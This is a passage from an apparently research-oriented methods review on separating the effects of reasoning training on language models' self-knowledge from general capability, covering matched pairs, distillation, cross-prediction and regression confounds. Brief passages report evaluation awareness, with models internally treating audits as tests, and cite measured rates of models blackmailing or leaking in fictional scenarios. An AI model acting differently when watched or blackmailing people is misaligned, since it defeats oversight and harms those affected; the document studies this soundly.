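If two equally capable models had different training, general capability cannot explain a gap in self-knowledge between them. In the sum g·b + d, equal capability gains make the capability part, g·b, the same for both models, so any gap is a difference in d. That difference could come from self-modeling pressure, imitation or reporting.

### What to match

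Researchers should match models on the capability that the self-knowledge test requires. If the test concerns confidence in trivia answers, the models should be equally accurate on that trivia. If the test asks a model whether its answer to a sum would be even, the model has to work out the sum without writing anything down and then check whether the result is even. Trivia accuracy is a poor guide to either skill. A researcher can measure both with a control question that doesn't refer to the model, such as whether the correct answer to the sum is even.

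A single benchmark can rank two models in the wrong order. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, tested several models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-32B using reinforcement learning alone. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, DAPO-32B scored 50.6% and SimpleRL-32B 27.3%. On MATH500, where most problems are easier, DAPO-32B scored 68.0% and SimpleRL-32B 89.2%. The researchers suspect that DAPO-32B did badly on MATH500 because all of its training problems had whole-number answers. A study that matched models on MATH500 alone would have treated DAPO-32B as the weaker of the two.

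Grading rules can also create a false difference in capability between models. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) graded a 1.5-billion-parameter model's mathematics answers in two ways. Strict grading required the right answer in the format used in training, while lenient grading ignored the format. A short run of reinforcement learning raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of answers in the required format from 9.2% to 53.3%. Lenient accuracy changed much less. Adding a few directions, mostly related to formatting, to the untrained model's activations raised its strict accuracy to 19.2%. Longer training did improve reasoning, raising lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Lenient grading is usually the safer way to match models, since strict grading would pair the trained model with a base model that reasons better.

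### How close is close enough

If two models each score 74% on separate sets of 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their true accuracy runs from about −5 to +5 percentage points. Giving both models the same questions and sampling several answers to each narrows the interval, but the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that the models are equal.

The size of the capability gap a study can tolerate depends on b, the amount by which self-knowledge rises with each unit of capability. If b is 0.5, a hidden capability gap of 5 points produces a self-knowledge gap of 2.5 points, which would ruin a study of a 3-point effect but hardly matter for a 20-point effect. A researcher can therefore multiply the largest capability gap consistent with the data by a high estimate of b, and check that the result is well below the self-knowledge gap in question.

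Choosing models because their scores match also creates a problem called regression to the mean. In a hypothetical example, a large group of reasoning models has an average true capability of 70, and a large group of chat models has an average of 60. Within each group, true capability and benchmark noise each have a standard deviation of 5. A researcher picks one model from each group because both scored 65.

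The reasoning model scored below its group's average, so it probably had some bad luck. The chat model scored above its group's average and probably had some good luck. With capability and noise equally variable, the best estimate of each model's true capability lies halfway between its score and its group's average:

reasoning model: 70 + 0.5 · (65 − 70) = 67.5

chat model: 60 + 0.5 · (65 − 60) = 62.5

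The "matched" models differ by 5 points on average. At b = 0.6, that difference would give the reasoning model 3 points more self-knowledge even if training had no direct effect. This error biases the comparison toward the hypothesis of self-modeling pressure.

In general, the hidden gap equals (1 − reliability) times the difference between the group averages. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in capability, which is 0.5 here. Averaging four benchmarks with independent noise raises it to 0.8 and cuts the hidden gap to 2 points. Testing the chosen pair again on new questions also reveals the gap, because the two models' scores move apart. The same problem arises when a researcher keeps only the questions on which two models did equally well, because luck partly determined which questions those were. Selecting models on a capability that training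 has changed can also bias the comparison, even when the scores contain no noise.

### Equal in one attempt or in many

After reinforcement learning, "equally capable" has at least two meanings. A model's first-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, is its average chance of solving a problem in one try. Its pass@k is its average chance of solving a problem at least once in k tries. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, that chance is

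1 − (1 − p)^k

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, give an example of two models attempting three problems. The first model solves them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and the second solves each with probability 0.5. On a single attempt, the first model averages 60% and the second 50%. Over 256 attempts, the second model solves practically everything, while the first averages about 85% because it often fails the third problem every time.

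RLVR seems to push models toward the uneven pattern. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained with RLVR in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them with more attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guessing does not seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems each model had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

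Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities set the limit on what its trained version can do. Later work doesn't support that as a general rule. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR. The model lost more problems than it gained, so the average hid the improvement. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training can narrow the set of solvable problems and prolonged training can widen it. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a staged form of reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate to 100% on a family of synthetic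 programming problems.

Models are hard to match on capability, whichever side is right about the limits of reinforcement learning, because two checkpoints can be about equal on one measure and clearly different on another. In Chen and colleagues' run, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks barely moved between epochs 5 and 20, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends also reporting the problems that the base model solved but the trained model did not, because an average hides them.

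The spread of success rates also affects self-knowledge scores. Suppose one model has a 50% chance on every question, and another always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. Both have a first-attempt accuracy of 50%. The best possible AUROC for forecasting their successes is 0.5 for the first model, because its successes are random, and 1 for the second. Yue and colleagues found that RLVR makes success rates near 100% and success rates of exactly zero more common. RLVR can therefore make a model's successes easier to forecast at the same first-attempt accuracy, both for the model itself and for any other forecaster.

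A study of forecasts should therefore match models on the spread of their success rates as well as the average, or report each score as a share of the best score possible for that model. Blandfort and Pawar similarly divide the observed correlation by an estimate of what a perfect predictor would reach, given the noise in each model's measured behavior.

### Building a matched pair by distillation

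A researcher can make a matched pair of models instead of searching for one. They train a model with reinforcement learning, collect its answers, and teach the original base model to imitate them. The student has the same starting point as its teacher and has learned from similar text, but it has never received rewards for its own attempts.

Kim and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a public version of it trained by reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematics problems. For comparison, they also trained each model on its own answers. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem and kept up to eight correct ones.

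| Model | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Base model trained on its own correct answers | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement-trained model | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| Reinforcement-trained model trained on its own correct answers | 84.4% | 74.4% |
| Base model trained on the reinforcement-trained model's answers | 80.5% | 74.2% |

The student scored 74.2% on the test problems, and its teacher scored 74.8%. Regression to the mean is less of a concern here because nobody had to select the student from many candidates based on its score. It would be more of a concern if a researcher saved many checkpoints of the student and kept the one that happened to score closest to the teacher.

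Kim and colleagues studied mathematics, but a pair like this would also suit a study of self-knowledge well. If the teacher knows more about itself than the student does, neither first-attempt accuracy nor exposure to the teacher's answers explains the gap, and the leading candidate is something about learning from its own rewarded attempts. The base model trained on its own answers would be a useful third model to compare. It went through the same kind of fine-tuning and gained only 0.8 points, so testing it would show whether fine-tuning on worked solutions changes self-knowledge without much change in capability.

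The result is harder to interpret if the student does as well as the teacher. Capability might explain both scores, or the student might have copied the teacher's way of talking about itself. Hu and colleagues show how easily such copying can happen. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on DeepSeek-R1's answers to 920 competition problems, without removing the wrong ones. The student picked up R1's habit of interrupting itself with words like "wait" and "maybe". By GPT-4o's count, its answers to the 2024 AIME problems contained an average of 7.6 passages in which it monitored its own reasoning. Models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone showed far fewer. When the researchers blocked the student from producing these words, it sometimes switched to Chinese to express the same doubts.

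How much a student can copy depends on its teacher. Kim and colleagues' reinforcement-trained model used fewer words of reflection than its base model, so its student had little self-doubt to imitate. A researcher can check for copying by scoring the student's statements twice, once against its own record and once against the teacher's. A student that has learned about itself should express doubt on the problems it fails, whereas the doubts of a student that has only copied should fit the teacher's failures better. The check needs a fair number of problems on which one model succeeds and the other fails, since both explanations predict the same doubts on the rest.

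The choice of teacher also affects whether the pair is matched. Kim and colleagues examined a different 1.5-billion-parameter student, which DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 of R1's answers. In 256 attempts it solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 56.7% for the base model. A student trained only on a stronger teacher's solutions to problems the base model could already solve did not show this gain. Kim and colleagues infer that distillation widens the set of solvable problems only when the teacher adds new knowledge. A teacher trained from the student's own base model has less new knowledge to add, so it is the better choice for a matched pair. The student's pass@k still needs checking, because models with equal first-attempt accuracy can differ in pass@k.

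Models with similar scores can also have learned quite different things. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to turn base models into reasoning models without retraining them. The base model generated the text, and wherever the reasoning model predicted a different next word, a classifier used the reasoning model's activations to choose a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The researchers then added a vector to the base model's activations to produce that step. This closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, but only about 11% when they were distilled. Reinforcement learning seems to have mostly taught the models when to use skills they already had, while distillation seems to have added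 new ones.

The models in that experiment were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger and has a different base model, so the contrast may be smaller when student and teacher share a base. The experiment still shows that a gap in self-knowledge between matched models might come from how each one solves problems, even if neither models itself.

### Predicting oneself and predicting others

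In cross-prediction, two models try to predict the behavior of one of them, the target. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used this design to test whether models have privileged access to facts about their own behavior.

The researchers gave a model a prompt inside a hypothetical question, such as "Suppose you were asked to complete this sentence. What would be the second character of your response?" They also asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without any chain of thought. The researchers then ran the original prompt separately and compared the real response with the prediction. Asking for a property of the response stops the model from passing the test by just answering the prompt.

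Without special training, models' predictions of their own behavior were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, drawn from six datasets, and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

That rise could come from learning general patterns in the examples. To test this, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. These examples came from the first model after its own fine-tuning, which gave the second model a slight advantage because it trained on the same behavior it had to predict. The table gives the accuracy for each combination of predictor and target.

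| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama predicted itself 17 points better than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. Training in both directions is what makes this convincing. If GPT-4o were simply a better predictor, it would do better on both targets, and if Llama were simply easier to predict, both predictors would do better on Llama. Assuming that such effects add up, they cancel when one adds the two self-predictions, subtracts the two cross-predictions and halves the result:

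(48.5 + 49.4 − 31.8 − 36.6) / 2 ≈ 14.8 points

This is the average self-advantage of the pair. GPT-3.5 had almost none, at 0.8 points.

GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so a shortage of examples does not explain its poor results. The training examples gave only the most likely response, yet a self-trained Llama could also estimate how often it would give each of several responses. On one task, the average error in those estimates fell from 23.0 to 8.7, compared with 21.3 for the cross-trained model.

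Binder and colleagues changed the behavior of a GPT-4o model that they had already trained to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to ordinary prompts, none of which asked the model about itself. On prompts where its behavior had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorized a description of itself should have kept predicting the old behavior. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers didn't test whether another model could predict the new behavior after seeing the same 1,000 responses.

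Models beat the guesser only when the answers were short. They could not beat it at predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by silently working out the start of its answer and then identifying the property from that, which would fail for long answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that this self-simulation could produce the model's whole advantage over the guesser.

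The advantage also disappeared on a more practical task, predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 76.5% of the time. Self-prediction training did not carry over to most other tests of self-knowledge. On a benchmark of situational awareness, the models improved only on a task similar to those they had trained on.

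*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar failure in two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which were trained to judge claims about how their answers would change if the prompt changed. The training helped considerably, including on prompts from a new source. But each model judged claims about itself no better than the other model did after training on the same data, so what it learned was also available to an outside model.

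### The problem of similarity

A model can predict itself well because it has privileged access, or because it resembles the target more than any other model does. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise the second explanation as an objection to the cross-prediction design. Llama and GPT-4o have different training data and behave differently. If each model predicts that others will behave as it would, Llama will predict Llama's behavior more accurately than GPT-4o does, even without privileged access.

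The three researchers tested the idea on 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Some pairs were nearly identical, such as OLMo 2 models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For each pair of sentences, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

Direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

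The prompted measure, Meta, is the model's preference when a researcher asks it which sentence is better English. They then calculated how well model A's prompted preferences correlated with model B's direct preferences, for every A and B, including cases where A and B were the same model. In simplified form, their regression was

correlation(Meta of A, Direct of B) = β₀ + β₁ · similarity(A, B) + β₂ · same(A, B)

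where "same" is 1 if A and B are one model and 0 otherwise. Similarity was the correlation between the two models' direct preferences. Privileged access would show up as a positive β₂, meaning that a model predicts itself better than its similarity to itself would lead one to expect.

They found no advantage for models paired with themselves. Across 294 pairs of sentences on which models disagreed, similarity predicted the correlation, with a slope of 0.10. After controlling for similarity, pairs of unrelated models and pairs from the same family did slightly better than models paired with themselves, by 0.05. Pairs of models that differed only in their random start did not do significantly better or worse than a model paired with itself. A second experiment, on next-word choice, gave the same result for encyclopedia text, news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

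This makes it hard to accept any self-advantage measured against a very different model, but the null result has limits. The prompts were about English, not about the model, so a model with excellent self-knowledge might still have answered from its knowledge of grammar. The correlations were also weak, never above 0.25, so a same-model effect would be hard to detect. And because a model's similarity to itself is always exactly 1, the result depends on the relationship staying linear up to that point. If the benefit of similarity levels off among close relatives, the regression line overestimates the correlation expected for a model paired with itself, which could hide a real advantage. The comparison with near-identical models avoids this problem and is the strongest part of the evidence. Song, Mahowald and Hu acknowledge that results might differ for larger closed models. Unlike Binder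 and colleagues, they did not train their models to predict themselves.

The best comparison model is therefore a closely related model of equal capability, such as the distilled student described earlier, which shares the target's base, scores about the same and was trained on the target's answers. But if two models respond identically to every prompt, each predicts the other as well as itself, and the self-advantage is zero however accurately they predict themselves. Only prompts on which the two behave differently are informative.

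### Self-advantage without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for a self-advantage in models that nobody had fine-tuned for the purpose. The π in the title is the standard symbol for a model's policy, the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs. Their benchmark has four tasks, and the model may not use a chain of thought when it makes its prediction:

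- naming the word that will appear at a given position in its own response;
- predicting which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length;
- picking out which of several similar prompts led it to write a given text;
- writing clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of itself can then guess.

Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This suggests that the advantage does not depend on self-prediction training. But the researchers did not control for similarity between models, so the objection of Song, Mahowald and Hu applies. A model that picks out the prompt behind its own text may be recognizing the response it would have written, and a closely related model might do just as well. The clue-writing task also adds little evidence, since nearly every model scored above 90%.

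When GPT-5.2 was asked to predict the choice it would make on a dilemma after reasoning, its predictions were closer to its eventual choice than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that the model has access to its long-term behavior. A simpler reading is that the request for a prediction leads the model to analyze the dilemma more carefully, which would bring its answer closer to the reasoned choice even without self-knowledge. The same researchers found that the request spread attention more widely over the dilemma in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and they think this leads to a more careful analysis. Asking a different model to predict GPT-5.2's choice, with the same wording, would help to separate the two readings.

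Blandfort and Pawar's results are less favorable to a self-advantage. When their models saw the exact test items, each model's predictions fit its own behavior only 0.02 better, in correlation, than they fit the behavior of other models. Part of the reason may be how little there was to find on some tests. They estimate the share of a model's measurable behavior that is specific to it as

1 − (r / c)²

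where r is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that the noise allows. The share is about 0.04 for which subjects a model finds hard, because models largely agree about that, and about 0.97 for following policies in long agent tasks. A study that looks for a self-advantage in knowing which subjects one is good at will probably find nothing, whatever reasoning training does. Behavior on which models really differ gives it a fair chance, although long agent tasks are hard for anyone to forecast.

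### The change in self-advantage

A self-advantage measured at one moment does not show where it came from. A reasoning model that predicts itself 8 points better than a close relative does might have had the same advantage before reasoning training began. The quantity of interest is the change:

change in self-advantage = (S₁ − O₁) − (S₀ − O₀)

S is the model's accuracy at predicting itself, O is a comparable model's accuracy at predicting it, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after training. Suppose S rises from S₀ = 40% to S₁ = 55%, and O rises from O₀ = 34% to O₁ = 47%. The self-advantage, S − O, then grows from 6 points to 8. Since the comparison model gained 13 points too, only 2 of the model's 15 points are specific to predicting itself.

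Subtracting O removes changes that make the target easier for any model to predict. Such changes are likely, since Kim and colleagues found that a model's answers became less varied after reinforcement learning. But subtracting O removes the effect of general capability only if the comparison model also becomes more capable. If the researcher had kept the old comparison model, and it reached only 38% on the new target, the self-advantage would appear to rise from 6 points to 17, mostly because the comparison model was now less capable than the target. The measurement therefore requires four models: the target before and after training, and a comparison model of equal capability for each.

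The similarity between the target and its comparison model also has to stay constant. If training makes the target behave less like the comparison model, O falls and the self-advantage grows, even though the target has learned nothing about itself. A researcher can check this by measuring how often the two models give the same response before and after training.

Another risk is a floor effect, in which every model scores so near the baseline that the test cannot detect a change. Binder and colleagues' models, for example, could barely predict themselves before fine-tuning. Giving all four models in the comparison the same short course of prediction training would raise their scores above the baseline. The training can also change how a model behaves, as Blandfort and Pawar found, so the researcher has to measure the target's behavior after the training and score all predictions against that.

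## Regressing self-knowledge scores on general benchmarks

Regression uses every model that has both a self-knowledge score and general benchmark scores, whereas a matched comparison uses only two or four models. The regression estimates how much self-knowledge models usually have at each level of general capability, so it can show whether reasoning models have more than their capability predicts.

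### The capabilities score

The method needs one number for each model's general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, built such a number to find out whether benchmarks that developers present as tests of safety mostly measure capability. They made a table of 26 chat models and 12 general benchmarks, which included exam questions, common-sense reasoning and grade-school mathematics. They then calculated each model's capabilities score in three steps:

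1. Rescale the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most.
3. Multiply each of the model's rescaled scores by the weight of that benchmark, and add up the results.

A single number summarizes benchmark scores well only if the scores tend to rise and fall together. They mostly did, since the first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct had a capabilities score of 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat had −7.56.

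Ren and colleagues then measured the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a conversation test meant to reflect human preferences. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, so MT-Bench was hardly distinct from a capability test.

A study of reasoning training has to go a step further and separate reasoning models from the others. It fits the equation

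S = a + bC + cR + error

where S is the self-knowledge score, C is the capabilities score, and R is 1 for models with reasoning training and 0 for models without it. The slope b is the rise in self-knowledge that goes with each unit of capability, and c is the remaining gap between reasoning models and chat models at the same C. A simpler version fits a line to the chat models alone and looks at each reasoning model's residual, its actual score minus the score that the line predicts. If the line is S = 50 + 4C, a reasoning model with C = 3 should score 62. If it scores 68, its residual is 6.

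The coefficient c is meant to estimate d, the direct path from training to self-knowledge. Even a perfect estimate would not show whether that path consists of self-modeling pressure, imitation or reporting.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a newer way to calculate C that also combines many benchmarks into a single scale. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a version with better-justified estimates of the uncertainty in each model's score. Those estimates matter here because uncertainty about C is the main reason the regression fails.

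### How noise in C creates a false effect

Let C be a model's true capability and C* its measured capability, which is C plus noise. The reliability λ is the share of the variation in C* within each group of models that comes from real differences in capability. Suppose reasoning training has no direct effect on self-knowledge, and reasoning models are on average more capable than chat models by Δ.

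Noise in C* flattens the slope within each group. If a model's C* is one unit above its group's average, part of that difference is probably noise, so its true capability is on average only λ above. Its self-knowledge is therefore higher by bλ on average, and the regression gives a slope of bλ instead of b.

Noise does not flatten the gap between the two groups, because it averages out over many models. Reasoning models score bΔ higher on self-knowledge, all of it due to capability. But the regression uses its flattened slope and attributes only bλΔ to capability. It assigns the rest to reasoning training:

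false effect = bΔ − bλΔ = b(1 − λ)Δ

With b = 1, λ = 0.8 and Δ = 1 standard deviation, the false effect is 0.2, so one fifth of the gap appears to be a direct effect of training even though capability explains all of it. Regression to the mean produces the same error in matched pairs.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation between them. But when the control was people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 simulations of 120 days each.

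Testing more models makes the mistake more likely. In the example with a false effect of 0.2, suppose half of the models are reasoning models, capability has a variance of 1 within each group, and everything else that affects self-knowledge adds a variance of 0.3. With 40 models, the standard error of c is about 0.24, and the false effect is significant about 13% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 400 models, the standard error falls to about 0.08, and the false effect is significant about 73% of the time.

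A researcher who knows the reliability can correct for it:

corrected c = fitted c − fitted slope · Δ · (1 − λ)/λ

In the example, this gives 0.2 − 0.8 · 1 · 0.25 = 0, the correct value. When the reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis with a range of assumed values. With a fitted c of 0.3, a fitted slope of 0.8 and Δ = 1, the corrected effect stays positive only if λ is above about 0.73. Westfall and Yarkoni also recommend structural equation models, which treat capability as a hidden variable measured by several benchmarks and estimate the noise along with the effects.

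Researchers can easily overestimate λ. They often estimate it by splitting a benchmark's questions into halves and checking whether both halves rank the models in the same order. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found split-half reliabilities of 0.96 for MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and 0.97 for GPQA, a set of hard science questions. These figures show only that the choice of questions added little noise. A self-knowledge test might also depend on mental arithmetic or planning, which neither benchmark measures well, and differences between models in those skills would still affect the adjusted scores.

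### Why more benchmarks only partly help

Averaging several benchmarks raises the reliability of C. Four measures with independent noise and a reliability of 0.8 each have a combined reliability of 0.94, which cuts the false effect from 0.2 to 0.06. But benchmarks share some errors. For instance, a developer who trains a model heavily on exam questions raises its scores on all exam-style benchmarks at once. If half of the noise is common to all benchmarks, adding more of them cannot bring the false effect below about 0.11.

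Entering every benchmark into the regression as a separate variable does not solve the problem either. With 12 benchmarks, the regression would estimate 14 coefficients, including a and c. A panel of 26 models, like Ren and colleagues', would leave only 12 degrees of freedom for estimating the error.

The measure can also be wrong by different amounts for reasoning models and chat models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested a method in which AI judges compare transcripts from pairs of models to predict their capabilities. Judges that predated reasoning models underestimated the mathematical capabilities of reasoning models from early 2025. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts roughly halved the mean squared error for five reasoning models, but it was still 3.37, compared with 0.24 for three models without reasoning training. The gap is large,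 but it comes from only eight models, and a capabilities score built from benchmarks might not have the same fault.

If C* understates the capability of reasoning models by an amount m, the false effect becomes

b(1 − λ)Δ + bλm

With m = 0.3 and the other values as before, it rises from 0.2 to 0.44. Adding benchmarks with the same fault doesn't reduce m. The error can also go the other way, because reasoning training concentrates on mathematics and code, and many general benchmarks test mathematics. If C* overstates the capability of reasoning models by 0.5, the false effect is −0.2, which would hide a real direct effect of the same size. A researcher can test for this by calculating C with and without the mathematics and coding benchmarks. If c changes a lot, it depends on what one counts as general capability.

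### Adjusting for something that training changed

The regression treats capability (C) as a background variable, but reasoning training itself raises capability. The total effect of training on self-knowledge is g·b + d, where g·b is the effect through capability and d is the direct effect. Holding C constant removes g·b, which is appropriate when a researcher wants to estimate the direct effect. However, training can greatly improve self-knowledge even when a study reports "no effect after adjusting for capability."

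A less obvious problem is that the adjustment can bias the estimate of d even when C contains no noise. Suppose that the quality of a model's pretraining data, U, raises both its capability and its self-knowledge:

C = gR + U

S = bC + dR + wU

The researcher cannot observe U. But the first equation means that U = C − gR, and putting this into the second gives

S = (b + w)C + (d − wg)R

The regression therefore estimates d − wg instead of d. With g = 1, w = 0.3 and no direct effect (d = 0), c is −0.3, so reasoning training seems to harm self-knowledge. This happens because a chat model that matches a reasoning model's capability without reasoning training must have had better pretraining data, which also gave it more self-knowledge. In practice, many things other than U affect capability, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it.

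In this example the bias is negative, whereas random noise in C produces a positive one. The two biases could cancel out, but a researcher has no good way to know whether they do.

Self-knowledge might also improve capability, since a model that can identify which of its steps are unreliable can check them and get more benchmark questions right. Suppose capability has no effect on self-knowledge, training directly raises self-knowledge by d, and each unit of self-knowledge raises the capabilities score by one unit. If self-knowledge and the other influences on the capabilities score vary equally within each group, the regression estimates a direct effect of d/2 instead of d, and a slope for capability of 0.5 instead of zero.

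A researcher could reduce this problem by measuring C on short factual questions that models answer without a chain of thought, because self-checking helps less there. But reasoning training may hardly change performance on those questions, in which case C would miss most of the capability gain that the regression is supposed to remove. It is therefore safer to report c for both versions of C.

### Families, release dates and ceilings

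The usual standard errors assume that each model is a separate piece of evidence. But models from one developer share data and training methods, and sometimes a base model or a teacher. Suppose a panel has 40 models, five from each of eight developers, and each developer's models are either all reasoning models or all chat models. If the residuals of models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, the panel is worth only about

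40 / (1 + 4 · 0.5) ≈ 13

independent models for estimating c. Giving each family its own intercept helps, since c then comes only from comparisons within families, but it requires families that contain both kinds of model. The slope can differ between families too, as it did between the Claude models and the others in the coding study by Barkan, Black and Sourbut.

Reasoning models also tend to be newer and larger than chat models. A newer model has probably seen more text about AI systems and how researchers test them, which could raise its self-knowledge even without reasoning training. Adding the release date to the regression separates the effect of recency from that of reasoning training only if the panel includes some recent chat models. If R and the release date correlate at 0.8, including the date makes the standard error of c about two-thirds larger.

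Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model internally treated an audit as a test and let that affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports strong signs in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post attributes the rise to general capabilities. That may be right, but newer models also differ in their training, and four models from one developer are not enough to separate these causes.

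The regression also assumes that the relationship between capability and self-knowledge is a straight line. Suppose typical self-knowledge scores are 50% at C = −1, 70% at C = 0 and only 80% at C = 1, where the test nears its ceiling. If the chat models lie between −1 and 0, a line through them predicts 90% at C = 1. A reasoning model that scores 80% there is typical for its capability but has a residual of −10 points. A ceiling on the general benchmarks gives the best models positive residuals instead, because it makes them look less capable than they are. When few chat models are as capable as the reasoning models, c depends mostly on the assumed shape of the relationship.

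### How stable the results are

Wang and colleagues tested how much results of this kind depend on ordinary choices in the analysis. They studied the safety of AI agents rather than self-knowledge, but they also adjusted scores for general capability and examined what remained. They ran up to 22 models from nine developers on four safety benchmarks, including R-Judge, which asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. They measured capability as the average of each model's standardized MMLU and GPQA scores.

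| Change in the analysis | Result affected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU and GPQA scores measured under one protocol instead of taken from providers | Weight of MMLU in the first principal component | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 18 models instead of 7 | Correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores | −0.64 | +0.02 |
| 20 models instead of 9 | Correlation between MMLU and R-Judge scores | +0.85 | +0.16 |
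| 40 models instead of 21 | Correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Ranks instead of raw scores | Variation that the first principal component explains | 48.7% | 40.8% |

The R-Judge scores in the table measure specificity, the share of harmless records that a model recognizes as harmless. With seven models, specificity seemed to trade off against refusing harmful tasks, but the trade-off disappeared with 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A self-knowledge study with only seven models could easily find an equally strong pattern by chance.

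Even 18 models provide little statistical power. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. Finding no significant c in a panel this small therefore does not rule out a moderate direct effect.

When Wang and colleagues switched to ranks, no component passed their test, which keeps a component only if it explains more than random data would. Their analysis combined three safety scores with only two capability scores, so one would expect a weaker first component than Ren and colleagues found. Still, the result shows that a researcher should not assume that such a component measures anything in particular, especially with so few models.

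The correlation with general capability also depended on the choice of outcome. Across the same 20 models, MMLU correlated at 0.16 with specificity on R-Judge but at 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which weights harmful and harmless records equally. Calibration error and AUROC could differ in the same way in a self-knowledge study. On a jailbreak test with a single attack, 11 of 22 models hit the ceiling by refusing every request. Averaging over three attacks removed the ceiling and raised the capability-adjusted correlation with AgentHarm from 0.50 to 0.72.

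Models from different developers still behaved very differently after the adjustment for capability. At about the same level on the MMLU and GPQA composite, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. More capable models tended to behave better among Anthropic's five (correlation 0.71) and worse among Qwen's five (−0.90). Wang and colleagues warn against a causal reading because the study included few models from each developer and the composite may miss relevant abilities. In a self-knowledge study, differences this large between developers could be mistaken for an effect of reasoning training if most of the reasoning models came from one or two developers.

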